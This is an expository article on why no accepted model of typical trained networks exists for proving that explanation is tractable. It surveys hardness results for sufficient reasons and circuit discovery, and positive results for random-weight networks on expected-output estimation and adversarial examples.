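# Why there is no accepted model of typical trained networks and realistic inputs for proving that explanation is tractable

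## What would count as a typical network and a realistic input, and why does it matter for explanation?

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called its weights. A training procedure sets the weights by starting from random values and repeatedly adjusting them until the network performs well on a collection of examples. The trained network may be able to read medical scans or write software, but training doesn't explain why a given input leads to a given output. Interpretability research tries to explain this, mostly so that people can check whether a system is safe to rely on, but also to help with finding faults or making a model smaller.

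Once someone defines exactly what an explanation is, finding one becomes a computational task, and researchers can ask how much time any algorithm needs for it. Since about 2020, computer scientists have proved that many such tasks are hard for neural networks, meaning that no fast algorithm completes them for every network unless a widely held conjecture is false. The proofs rely on networks constructed to be hard to explain, and trained networks could be much easier. Proving that they are easier requires a mathematical description of which networks training produces and which inputs they receive, but researchers have not agreed on one.

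### Explanation problems and how hard they can be

The hardness proofs mostly concern the multi-layer perceptron, the plainest kind of network. It passes a list of input features through a series of layers. Layer $i$ takes the previous layer's outputs $h_{i-1}$ and computes $h_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_{i-1}W_i + b_i)$, where $W_i$ holds the weights, $b_i$ holds constants called biases, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The last layer outputs 1 if its total is at least zero and 0 otherwise. Large language models contain blocks of this type, so the results are also relevant to them, at least for explanations of single neurons.

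An explanation problem is a computational task whose input is a network, often with one data point, and whose output is an explanation with some stated property. An instance of the problem is a particular set of weights, plus a particular data point if the problem needs one.

Two kinds of explanation matter most here. A sufficient reason is a set of input features whose current values guarantee the network's output, whatever values the other features take. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a journal that lets a machine reject papers. A paper is rejected because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, and nothing else about it could have changed the verdict. The full list of features is always a sufficient reason but a useless one, so the interesting problem is to find the smallest.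 A sufficient circuit is a subset of the network's neurons that reproduces the output when all other neurons are deleted. The circuit is local if it does this on a single input and global if it does so on every possible input.

Complexity theorists sort such problems into classes by difficulty. P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in time polynomial in the length of the input, which is what "tractable" usually means. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every yes-answer has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, and coNP contains those for which every no-answer has one. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield polynomial-time algorithms for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Almost everyone in the field believes that P and NP differ, in which case no NP-hard problem is tractable. NP is at the first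 level of the polynomial hierarchy. $\Sigma_2^p$, at the second level, contains problems of the form "is there a choice such that, for every reply, a condition holds?", where the condition can be checked in polynomial time. The class #P contains counting problems, such as how many solutions a formula has.

A finer measure of difficulty applies to problems with a natural small number $k$, such as the size of the explanation sought. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time $f(k)\cdot n^c$, where $n$ is the length of the input, $c$ is a constant and $f$ may grow arbitrarily fast. The running time can then grow exponentially with $k$, but only polynomially with $n$. W[1]-hard problems very probably have no such algorithm.

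All of this concerns worst-case hardness, which means that no efficient algorithm solves every instance. Proving it requires only a supply of hard instances, however rarely they arise in practice.

### The worst-case results

Barceló and colleagues wanted to test the folk belief that some models are easier to interpret than others. They worked out the complexity of the same four problems for free binary decision diagrams (a generalisation of decision trees), perceptrons (networks with no hidden layer, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold) and multi-layer perceptrons.

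| Problem | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multi-layer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest feature changes that flip the output | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Check a proposed sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Count the completions of a partial input that give output 1 | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The perceptron column shows a tractable case. Each feature pushes the total up or down by a known amount, so an algorithm can rank the features by how strongly their present values support the present output, keep the top $k$, and check whether the output stays the same under the least favourable setting of the rest. This ranking doesn't work with hidden layers, because what one feature contributes then depends on the others. A multi-layer perceptron can imitate any Boolean circuit, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$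 acts as a NOT gate and adding up $n$ inputs with a bias of $-(n-1)$ gives an AND gate. Any hard question about logical formulas therefore becomes a hard question about networks. Sufficient reasons are hard to find both because an algorithm has to pick the right set of features and because verifying even one set means showing that none of the exponentially many settings of the other features changes the output.

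All of these lower bounds for multi-layer perceptrons hold even at a small, fixed number of layers, so keeping networks shallow is of limited help. With a finer analysis, Barceló and colleagues found that depth does have some effect. Under a further conjecture, and with limits on how many digits each weight may have, finding the fewest input changes that flip the output is strictly easier for networks of 6 layers than for networks of 36.

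Sufficient circuits had to wait a few years for the same treatment. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, formalised a long list of circuit problems and settled most of them. The main results are these, with "open" where they leave the question unanswered:

| Problem | On one given input | On all inputs |
|---|---|---|
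| Sufficient circuit of bounded size | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Count sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard, in $\Sigma_2^p$ |
| Small set of neurons that carries a behaviour over when one copies in their activity from another input | NP-complete | NP-hard, in $\Sigma_2^p$ |
| Small set of neurons that meets every sufficient circuit | NP-hard, in $\Sigma_2^p$ | NP-hard, in $\Sigma_2^p$ |
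| Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | P | open |
| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and stay quiet on another | P | open |

The proof for the top row shows that finding a small sufficient circuit can be hard even in a simple network. It starts from the clique problem, which is to decide whether a graph (a set of points, called vertices, some pairs of which are joined by edges) contains a clique of $k$ vertices, all joined to one another. The network built from the graph has a single input neuron, then one neuron per vertex, then one neuron per edge, then an output neuron. An edge neuron is active only if both of its endpoint neurons are, and the output neuron gives a 1 only if at least $k(k-1)/2$ edge neurons are active. Suppose a sufficient circuit may have at most $k(k-1)/2 + k + 2$ neurons, which is eight for a triangle. It must include the input, the output and $k(k-1)/2$ edge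 neurons, so it has room for only $k$ vertex neurons. Those $k$ vertices can have $k(k-1)/2$ edges among them only if they form a clique, so finding the circuit means finding the clique.

This network has four layers, and every non-zero weight in it equals 1. Its other quantities, such as the largest bias and the size of the circuit, depend only on $k$. Since the clique problem is W[1]-hard, there is no fixed-parameter algorithm even when depth, weight size and circuit size are all limited. For sufficient reasons, Adolfi and colleagues proved hardness even for networks with only one hidden layer. Limiting the total number of neurons does make the problems fixed-parameter tractable, but only because an algorithm can then try every subset, which is impractical for a network of any interesting size.

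Quasi-minimal circuits are the main encouraging result in the table. The task is to find a sufficient circuit and one neuron whose removal breaks it, though the other neurons may be superfluous. If the neurons are deleted one by one, in any order, the output on a given input starts out right and ends up wrong, so it must switch at some point. A binary search can find such a point, and with it the circuit, in about twenty runs of a network with a million neurons. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular tools do roughly this in practice. The automated circuit discovery method of Conmy and colleagues removes components one at a time as long as the behaviour is preserved, so it runs in polynomial time. It is therefore unlikely to find the smallest circuits, but well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones.

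A sufficient reason stays sufficient when features are added, because the original features already fix the output. Circuits lack this property, since putting a neuron back into a circuit may push the output the wrong way. Perhaps for this reason, even finding a circuit of any size from which no set of neurons can be removed without breaking it is still listed as an open problem.

Adolfi and colleagues give two reasons for studying the worst case, even though nobody trains a network to contain cliques. They argue that so little is known about interpretability problems that it makes sense to find out first what is solvable with no extra assumptions. They also say experiments suggest that worst-case analysis captures a lower bound on real-world difficulty. A hardness theorem cannot establish that bound by itself, because the worst case is by definition at least as hard as the typical case.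 Any lower bound on the difficulty of explaining trained networks has to come from the experiments.

Adolfi and colleagues take seriously the possibility that real trained networks have internal structure that is "benevolent" to circuit discovery. For example, a network might be redundant, with many different circuits supporting the same behaviour. A rough search would then be more likely to find one of them, though the researcher would have several competing explanations and no way to choose. They conclude that the available evidence is against benevolent structure, citing studies in which existing tools returned circuits that were unfaithful to the network or larger than necessary, or in which results varied a good deal from task to task. These studies are a fair reason for doubt, but they are weak evidence of hardness. A tool can fail because the problem is hard on trained networks, because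 the tool is poor, or because it was actually solving the quasi-minimal problem. Adolfi and colleagues call for an empirical and formal study of learned weights that could later support average-case analysis, and Barceló and colleagues likewise list their focus on the worst case as a limitation.

### A network built from a graph

A small example, invented for illustration, makes the question concrete. Take a building with cameras at the junctions and corridors between them. Treat the cameras as the vertices of a graph and the corridors as its edges. Feature $x_i$ is 1 if camera $i$ works and 0 if it is broken. For each corridor $(i,j)$ the network has one hidden unit,

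$$u_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_i - x_j),$$

which equals 1 when both cameras are broken and 0 otherwise. The output is 1 when the hidden units add up to less than 1/2, so exactly when every corridor has a working camera at one end or the other.

Suppose all cameras work. The output is 1, and someone asks for a sufficient reason. Hold the cameras in a set $S$ at 1 and let the rest do anything. The worst that can happen is that all the rest break at once, and the output survives this only if every corridor has an end in $S$. Graph theorists call such a set a vertex cover. At the all-ones input, then, the sufficient reasons of this vertex-cover network are exactly the vertex covers of the graph, and the smallest sufficient reason is the smallest vertex cover. Finding that is a classic NP-complete problem. (Barceló and colleagues use a close relative of this network in one of their own proofs,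 starting from the input in which every feature is 0.)

Suppose four cameras stand in a row, 1-2-3-4, with three corridors between them. One camera cannot be enough, because corridors 1-2 and 3-4 have no camera in common. Two are enough if they are {2,3}, {1,3} or {2,4}, since each of these pairs covers every corridor. The pair {1,4} is not enough, because cameras 2 and 3 might both break, in which case the unit for corridor 2-3 changes to 1 and the output flips. This tiny network therefore has three equally short explanations for the same decision, which is a minor problem for anyone who wants a single explanation.

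A graph this small can be solved by inspection. For large graphs, two methods partly help. The fast one starts with all cameras and drops them one at a time as long as the remaining set is still a cover. The result has no spare members, but it can be far from the smallest cover. Suppose one central camera overlooks ten corridors that each lead to a camera of their own. If the procedure drops the central camera first, it ends up with ten cameras where one would do. The other method relies on the smallest cover being small. It picks any uncovered corridor, tries each of its two ends, since one must be in the cover, and repeats. If a cover of size $k$ exists, this search finds one within $2^k$ branches, about a million for $k = 20$, however large the building, so vertex cover is fixed-parameter tractable.

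The second escape is fragile. The one-hidden-layer network that Adolfi and colleagues use for sufficient reasons also has a hidden unit for each edge, but the unit is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i + x_j - 1)$, which is active when both ends are 1, and the output requires $k(k-1)/2$ active units. A sufficient reason of size $k$ at the all-ones input is now a clique, and the problem becomes W[1]-hard. This network has the same wiring and the same absolute weights as the camera network, and differs only in its signs and biases. The two networks would therefore fit equally well under a description of typical networks that covered only the distribution of weight sizes.

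Training would almost certainly never produce the camera network's exact weights. Each hidden unit has a weight of exactly -1 on two features and exactly 0 on all the others, whereas ordinary training from random starting values leaves almost no weights at exactly 0 or -1. But a trained network could be just as hard to explain, because a network's sufficient reasons depend only on the function it computes. Somebody could label thousands of camera configurations as safe or unsafe and train an ordinary network on them. If the network learned the rule without error, its smallest sufficient reason would still be the smallest vertex cover, whatever its weights. An algorithm that quickly explained every network trained this way would solve vertex cover on every graph for which the training succeeds.

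Real buildings may have easy graphs, and natural data may contain nothing that resembles a hard one. But we cannot tell from the weights alone, because these are claims about the data.

### Three distributions that are easy to confuse

Claiming that explanation is tractable for typical instances requires a probability distribution over instances. It has to be a joint distribution over weights and inputs, because both usually depend on the same source of data. Let $\mu$ be that source. Training takes a sample $T$ of data points from $\mu$ and a random seed $r$ and returns weights $W = \mathrm{Train}(T, r)$. The trained network then receives a data point $x$, which usually also comes from $\mu$, as when a network trained on chest scans is given a new chest scan. Drawing weights and inputs from unconnected distributions would instead describe a network that receives data unrelated to anything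 it has learned. The weights and the input are even more closely related if $x$ was itself in $T$.

Three different distributions can be involved, and authors do not always say which one they mean. The weight distribution determines which network is drawn, and the input distribution determines which data point's output needs explaining. Some definitions of explanation also include a distribution over the features that the explanation leaves free.

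Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, give the clearest example of a distribution inside the definition. They found ordinary sufficient reasons too strict for images, since an adversary can often flip a classifier's verdict by tampering with a small patch, so that a sufficient reason must cover most of the picture. They therefore let the output change with a small probability. A set $S$ of features is $\delta$-relevant for a function $\Phi$ at an input $x$ if

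$$\Pr_y\big[\Phi(y) = \Phi(x) \,\big|\, y_S = x_S\big] \ge \delta,$$

where the features outside $S$ take the values 0 and 1 independently and with equal probability. Setting $\delta = 1$ gives back the ordinary sufficient reason.

In the row of four cameras, 8 of the 16 configurations are safe when no camera is held fixed, so the empty set is 0.5-relevant. Holding camera 2 at 1 leaves only corridor 3-4 at risk and raises the probability to 3/4. With $\delta = 0.75$, one camera is therefore enough for an explanation, while the strict definition needs two. But the 3/4 depends on cameras failing independently. Suppose cameras 1 and 2 share a power supply, cameras 3 and 4 share another, and each supply fails half the time. Holding camera 2 at 1 then gives a probability of only 1/2, while {1,4}, which was not a sufficient reason before, now guarantees the output because a working camera implies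 a working partner. The explanations change because the assumed distribution of inputs changed, even though the network and the data point are the same.

Putting a distribution inside the definition does not make the problem tractable. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that for any $\delta$ strictly between 0 and 1, deciding whether a $\delta$-relevant set of a given size exists is complete for NP$^{\mathrm{PP}}$. This class combines the search of NP with the ability to answer questions about majorities, and is thought to lie well beyond NP. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee a set within a factor $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, where $d$ is the number of features. Returning all $d$ features already achieves a factor of $d$, so an efficient algorithm can guarantee almost no improvement on that. The theorem still allows worst-case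 choices of the function and the data point, and only the free features are random.

Which inputs count as possible matters even without probabilities. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) reports a digit classifier that needs eleven of its sixteen image blocks to keep its predictions unchanged on held-out data, and fifteen if every combination of block values may occur.

With the distributions apart, average-case tractability is easy to write down. Let $D_n$ be a joint distribution over instances $(W, x)$ of size $n$. An explanation problem is tractable on average for the sequence $D_1, D_2, \dots$ if there is an algorithm $A$, running in time polynomial in $n$, with

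$$\Pr_{(W,x)\sim D_n}\big[A(W,x)\ \text{is a correct explanation}\big] \ge 1 - \varepsilon(n),$$

where $\varepsilon(n)$ shrinks towards zero, for instance as $1/n$. "Correct" means whatever the problem demands, such as being a sufficient circuit of the smallest possible size. (Leonid Levin's classical definition is a stricter relative, in which the algorithm must always be right and only its running time may occasionally be bad.)

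We can't tell from worst-case theorems whether this formula holds. Adolfi and colleagues come closest when they rule out, for their hard problems, polynomial-time algorithms that err on only a small number of inputs of each size. But their result counts all possible networks equally, so an algorithm could fail on an enormous number of them and still be right almost every time on the networks that training produces.

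The formula requires a distribution for every size $n$, so the networks that exist are not enough to define it. They are a finite collection, and most were trained only once. For any single network and data point, the problem is trivially tractable, because some algorithm has the right answer built into it. A substantive result therefore needs a rule that defines a typical network of size $n$, even for sizes nobody has trained yet.

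### What a description would have to do

Many distributions would make the formula true. For example, if $D_n$ puts all its probability on networks whose weights are zero, explanation is easy because the output never changes and the empty set is a sufficient reason. We therefore need conditions on what counts as a good description, and researchers in another field have worked some out for the same problem.

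Clustering means sorting data points into groups of similar ones. The standard ways of stating it as an optimisation problem are NP-hard, yet people cluster data every day and seem content with the results. Some theorists concluded that clustering is hard only when it does not matter, that is, when the data has no meaningful groups to find. To support this, they proposed "clusterability" conditions under which fast algorithms provably work. *Computational Feasibility of Clustering under Clusterability Assumptions* (Ben-David, 2015) lists four requirements that such a condition would have to meet to support their conclusion. It should be reasonable to assume that most inputs people care about satisfy the condition. An efficient algorithm should find a good clustering whenever the condition holds. There should be an efficient way to test whether a data set satisfies it. Finally, some algorithm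 already in common use should provably do well under it.

The first three carry over to explanation, with small changes. A model of typical instances should hold for real networks and the inputs they receive (realism). One should be able to check whether it applies to a given network (checkability). It should also make at least one explanation problem provably easy (usefulness). Ben-David's demand about algorithms in common use matters too, because a model would have to meet it to explain why present-day circuit discovery works when it does. But a model that fails it could still lead to a better algorithm.

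Each requirement is easy to meet if one gives up another. Defining a typical network as one whose weights are all zero is checkable and useful, but nobody would want such a network. Defining it as whatever the training run produces is realistic, but as it stands, that definition contains nothing a mathematician can calculate with.

Ben-David concedes that checkability is more debatable than realism or usefulness, but his reason for wanting it also applies to circuit discovery. An algorithm with a guarantee for well-behaved inputs may return a poor answer on other inputs, and for most NP-hard problems there is no efficient way to tell how far an answer is from the best one. The user of a circuit discovery tool is in this position when the tool returns a circuit of 400 neurons and one of 40 might exist. A test for whether a network meets the model's conditions would also let researchers check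 many real networks and find out how realistic the model is.

A single network cannot confirm or refute a claim about the probabilities with which networks arise, so a distribution alone doesn't let us check whether a guarantee applies to that network. We can address this by proving that networks drawn from the distribution have some property with high probability, and separately that an algorithm succeeds on every network with that property. We can then check a given network for the property. If the network has it, the algorithm's guarantee holds whether or not the distribution was right.

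Work on clustering suggests that these requirements are hard to meet. *Clustering is Easy When ... What?* (Ben-David, 2015), a shorter companion paper, reviewed the conditions proposed up to then. Nearly all of them gave algorithms that stay efficient as the number of clusters grows, but only with parameters so strict that the clusters were nearly obvious without an algorithm. One condition required the distance between the nearest two cluster centres to be at least 200 times the average point's distance from its own centre. The single exception worked at any strength of the condition, but its algorithms become very slow when there are many clusters. Ben-David thought the right condition was probably still undiscovered. He also suspected that theorists had picked the wrong problem, since people who cluster data often want some meaningful structure and have no fixed objective in mind. Theorists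 may have made the same mistake with explanation, where it is far from clear that anyone needs the smallest circuit.

The conditions were also hard to check. Each refers to the best clustering of the data, for example by requiring that it stay the best after small disturbances, and finding the best clustering is the NP-hard problem that the condition was supposed to avoid. It would be easy to repeat this mistake with networks. The pattern "trained networks contain small sufficient circuits" may well be true, but testing it on a given network and input means deciding whether a sufficient circuit below a certain size exists, which is the NP-complete problem at the top of the table of circuit results.

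## Can trained weights be treated as independent random numbers?

The simplest model of a typical network describes its weights and nothing else, so a researcher can test it without first solving an explanation problem. It treats every weight as an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) centred on 0. For a ReLU network with $n$ neurons in each layer, the usual choice is

$$W_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(0, \tfrac{2}{n}\right),$$

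where $2/n$ is the variance. With $n = 256$, a typical weight is then about 0.09 above or below 0. The variance shrinks with $n$ because each neuron adds up $n$ weighted inputs. The 2 compensates for ReLU, which sets about half of the totals to 0 and so halves their mean square. Signals therefore stay about the same size from layer to layer.

Theorists study the model of independent random weights mainly because training starts from such weights. The model also defines a typical network for every size $n$, as average-case tractability requires, and it makes calculation possible, because a sum of many independent terms is nearly Gaussian. Some researchers have hoped that training preserves enough of the randomness for the model to remain a fair description. Daniely and Vardi (2020), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, describe the intuition that real weights "exhibit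 some 'random-like' properties", though their own results are mostly discouraging for anyone who wants to use it.

A network with purely random weights has learned nothing, so it is an unrealistic model of a trained network. It might still be a good starting point if explanation were provably easy for random weights, since the proof might also hold for weights that are somewhat less random.

### Estimating an average without running the network

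The most developed positive result comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that looks for mathematical ways to check that AI systems behave as intended. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, take the weights $\theta$ of one particular random network $M_\theta$ and estimate its average output,

$$\mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_n)}\left[M_\theta(X)\right],$$

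where the $n$ input features are also independent Gaussians. Much of the older theory of random networks fixes the input and averages over the weights. That average is 0 for every input here, because the last layer's weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so it gives no information about any particular network.

The obvious way to estimate the average output is to feed the network many random inputs and average the results. Reducing the error to about $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs, and each input requires about $n^2$ operations per layer, so the total time is of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ when the number of layers is fixed.

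Wu and colleagues use a method called cumulant propagation, which summarizes the whole distribution of activity in each layer with cumulants and carries that summary to the next layer, without ever running the network. First-order cumulants are the averages of the individual neurons, and second-order cumulants are their variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are 0 for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far a distribution is from being Gaussian.

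The version that stops at second order works as follows.

1. Start with the input distribution. Every feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and all covariances are 0.
2. At each multiplication by a weight matrix $W$, replace the list of means $\mu$ by $W\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ by $W\Sigma W^\top$. This step is exact.
3. At each ReLU, pretend that every neuron's total is Gaussian with the mean and variance just calculated. The mean and variance after ReLU are then one-dimensional integrals with known formulas. A total with mean 0 and variance 2, for example, becomes an output with mean 0.56 and variance 0.68.
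4. Multiply the covariance between any two neurons by the probability that the first is active and by the probability that the second is. If both probabilities are 1/2, a covariance of 0.1 becomes 0.025.
5. Repeat for every layer, and read off the means at the output.

The assumption in the third step is nearly true for wide random networks, because each total adds up many weakly related terms. For greater accuracy, the algorithm also tracks third-order cumulants, then fourth-order ones, and so on up to some order $K$. The mean squared error falls as $1/n^K$, while the computation needed for the basic version grows as $n^{K+1}$.

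Getting this error rate took two refinements. The covariance between two different neurons is small in a wide network, so a rough formula for it adds little error. But a neuron's variance doesn't shrink with width, and neither do some higher-order cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once, so Wu and colleagues calculate these repeated terms separately and more exactly. When $K$ is odd, they also track one extra number from the next order up. When they removed both refinements, the error stopped falling with width.

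Wu and colleagues prove two bounds for networks with a fixed number of layers, with the error averaged over the random weights. The basic algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time $O(n^2/\varepsilon^2)$, which only matches sampling. A version that stores the higher-order cumulants in compressed form takes $O(n/\varepsilon^2)$, a factor of $n$ faster. Both bounds require $\varepsilon$ to shrink no faster than some power of $1/n$, and the faster one also requires $\varepsilon^2$ to be at most of order $1/n^2$. The advantage is therefore proved only for accuracies at which sampling would need about $n^2$ runs or more, which is roughly 65,000 at width 256, ignoring constants. The proofs also assume that the activation function is a polynomial, which ReLU is not. They believe that further work could remove this restriction.

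Their experiments did use ReLU. At width 256, with compute measured in arithmetic operations, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for networks with 2 hidden layers and by 10 to 100 for networks with 4. With 8 hidden layers they did worse than sampling at $K = 4$, the highest order tried. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the method's error depends on the ratio of depth to width, so a wider network should restore the advantage. The error of sampling, however, doesn't grow with depth. The current code also often takes longer to run than sampling, despite the advantage in arithmetic operations.

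### How much does a mean explain?

The probability in the definition of a $\delta$-relevant set is an average over random values of the free features. The fixed features add a constant to each neuron in the first layer, which acts as a bias, and cumulant propagation can handle biases. If the free features are Gaussian, cumulant propagation could therefore estimate how good a proposed explanation is, even though a network's average output is not itself a circuit or a sufficient reason.

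But sampling can also do this, and for every network. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the weights, so checking a proposed set to within, say, 1% was already tractable. Gaussian weights only make this check faster.

Very small probabilities are more interesting because they are hard to estimate by sampling. If a set of features fixes the output in all but one case in a million, finding even a few exceptions by sampling takes millions of runs. For a worst-case network, telling a tiny probability from 0 can require solving an NP-complete problem. Wu and colleagues tested their method on this kind of task by replacing the last ReLU layer with a threshold that each neuron rarely passes. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error below 30%. It outperformed the alternatives down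 to probabilities nearly 100 times smaller. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes related methods for other random problems, including counting the solutions of random logical formulas.

Finding an explanation also requires searching over sets of features or neurons, which is harder to fit into the model. The guarantee is an average over random weights, so it applies to a set that someone chose before looking at the weights. A search uses the weights to pick the set that scores best. With exponentially many candidates, that set may well be one on which the estimate is wrong. Its weights are also no longer typical Gaussian draws, because the search selected them for what they do.

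### The smallest change that flips the output

One version of another explanation problem does become easy under the model. A contrastive explanation describes what would have had to be different for the output to change, for instance that a loan application would have succeeded with a slightly higher income. Barceló and colleagues showed that finding the fewest feature changes that flip the output is NP-complete for multi-layer perceptrons in general. One can also measure a change by its length, $\|\delta\|$, instead of by the number of features it involves. A short change that flips the output is called an adversarial example.

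Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study the function

$$f(x) = \frac{a_1\psi(w_1 \cdot x) + a_2\psi(w_2 \cdot x) + \dots + a_k\psi(w_k \cdot x)}{\sqrt{k}},$$

where $\psi$ is the activation function, each $a_\ell$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and each of the $k$ weight vectors $w_\ell$ has $d$ independent Gaussian entries of variance $1/d$. The verdict is the sign of $f(x)$. The input is fixed before anyone draws the weights, and has length $\sqrt d$, so that its features are about 1 in size.

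The proof for smooth activation functions uses three facts that hold with high probability. The output $f(x)$ is at most about 1 in size, because it is a sum of $k$ terms with random signs divided by $\sqrt k$. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$, which points in the direction of steepest increase, has length about 1. The curvature of $f$ is only about $1/\sqrt d$, so the gradient hardly changes over distances much smaller than $\sqrt d$. Near $x$, the network is therefore almost linear, with slope about 1 and a value not far from 0, so a single step of constant length along or against the gradient changes the sign of $f$.

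With $d = 10{,}000$ features, the input has length 100 and the change has length around 1, so a change about 1% as long as the input flips the verdict. Finding it takes little more than one forward and one backward pass through the network. Near-linearity also means that no nearby direction is much steeper, so a gradient step of the right length is close to the shortest change that flips the verdict.

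Bubeck and colleagues prove this for smooth activation functions at almost any width, as long as $k$ is not exponential in $d$. For ReLU, their proof also needs $k$ to be somewhat larger than $d$. An earlier proof by Daniely and Schacham, which uses several gradient steps, covers ReLU networks with far fewer neurons than features. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to a wider class of activation functions, again with a change that becomes negligible relative to the input as the network grows. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) addresses deeper networks.

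A gradient step changes every feature slightly, so it does little to show which few features mattered. If the function is nearly linear, one could instead rank the features by how much changing each one moves the output towards the other verdict, and change the most effective ones first, as in the perceptron case. Each feature contributes about $1/\sqrt d$, so on the order of $\sqrt d$ of them should be enough. This argument is only heuristic, because changing that many features by a full unit each moves the input about $d^{1/4}$, and at that distance the general bound on curvature is slightly too weak to rule out errors as large as $f$ itself.

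In the vertex-cover network from the previous section, by contrast, the gradient is exactly 0 when all cameras work, because the total in each hidden unit is $1 - 1 - 1 = -1$ and every unit is switched off. A gradient step therefore leaves the input unchanged, even though breaking the two cameras at the ends of any corridor flips the output. The theorem about random networks depends on a nonzero gradient, which structured networks need not have.

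Ordinary trained image classifiers resemble random networks in this respect. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2015 that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear, and showed experimentally that one gradient step often finds them. But Bubeck and colleagues point out that training a network on adversarial examples makes it fairly robust to single gradient steps, though attacks that take several steps may still succeed. So even in the most favourable case, how well the random-weight model fits a network depends on how that network was trained.

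The problem is also easy for a reason that makes the explanations less useful. For ReLU networks, Bubeck and colleagues note that their proof works equally well with the fixed direction $\sum_\ell a_\ell w_\ell$ in place of the gradient. This direction doesn't depend on the input, so essentially the same "explanation" applies to every decision the network makes. A user who asked why the network rejected a particular application would learn almost nothing about that application.

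### Random weights and adversarial inputs

In both positive results, the inputs do not depend on the weights. Daniely and Vardi dropped that restriction and studied the problem of learning, where a learner receives inputs paired with a hidden network's outputs and must find a rule that predicts the outputs for new inputs. Theorists already knew that this is hard for worst-case networks. Daniely and Vardi asked whether it becomes easy for most networks with random weights.

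The networks are small, with around $\log^2 n$ hidden ReLU neurons for $n$ input features. Each network adds up the outputs of these neurons and limits the sum to the range from 0 to 1. The first-layer weights are independent draws from a Gaussian or another common distribution. After the draw, an adversary who knows the weights chooses the distribution of inputs. The learner must run in polynomial time and, with probability at least 3/4, return a rule whose mean squared error is at most 1/10.

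The hardness proof needs an assumption about random logical formulas. A K-SAT formula has $n$ true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of $K$ listed variables to have a stated value. In a random formula, each clause is chosen independently and uniformly from all possible clauses. A random formula with more than some constant times $n$ clauses almost certainly has no solution. Refuting random formulas means telling them apart from formulas that do have a solution. More clauses make this easier because contradictions are easier to find. The best algorithms that Daniely and Vardi cite need about $n^{K/2}$ clauses for larger $K$. The random K-SAT assumption is that for every $d$ there is some $K$ for which no efficient algorithm can refute random formulas with $n^d$ clauses.

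The assumption that random formulas are hard to refute is stronger than the assumption that P and NP differ, and it is itself about average-case difficulty. Daniely and Vardi think it would probably take a dramatic breakthrough to derive the hardness of learning from the usual worst-case assumptions. A good learner could tell examples labelled by a network from examples labelled by coin flips, because only the network's labels are predictable. The proof shows that any efficient way of telling them apart could also be used to refute random formulas.

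The most instructive step makes the weights random. Let $W$ be the weight matrix of a network from a family that is already known to be hard to learn, draw a random invertible matrix $M$, and replace each input $x$ by $x' = (M^\top)^{-1}x$ while keeping its label. Then

$$(MW)^\top x' = W^\top M^\top (M^\top)^{-1} x = W^\top x,$$

so a network with weights $MW$ gives exactly the same outputs on the new inputs as the old network did on the old ones. In the hard family that Daniely and Vardi use, each hidden neuron reads its own block of features with weights of $+1$ and $-1$. This allows them to choose the distribution of $M$, without knowing $W$, in such a way that the entries of $MW$ are independent Gaussians. A learner that coped with Gaussian weights could then learn the hard family as well. The structure that made the problem hard has moved from the weights into the inputs, and an inspection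 of the weights would find only noise.

The resulting inputs need not be extreme. For a type of convolutional network (one that applies the same weights to successive patches of the input) with a standard random initialisation, the hardness holds even if every input has length at most $\sqrt n$, the length of an input with $n$ features of size 1.

A corollary matters more for modeling typical networks. Under the K-SAT assumption, no property shared by most random networks is enough to make learning easy for all input distributions. Suppose a property $P$, such as having no unusually large weights or having weight vectors that point in well-separated directions, holds with probability at least 0.9 for random weights. If an algorithm could learn each network with property $P$ with probability 0.9, it would learn a random network with probability at least $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. That exceeds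 the success probability of 3/4 that Daniely and Vardi ruled out.

The previous section suggested proving that typical networks have some checkable property and that an algorithm succeeds whenever the property holds. For learning with arbitrary inputs, the corollary rules out this approach for every weight distribution that Daniely and Vardi consider. A property that helps would have to be rare among random networks. Daniely and Vardi leave finding such "unnatural" properties as an open question. If training produces them, the independent-Gaussian model is the wrong model for finding them.

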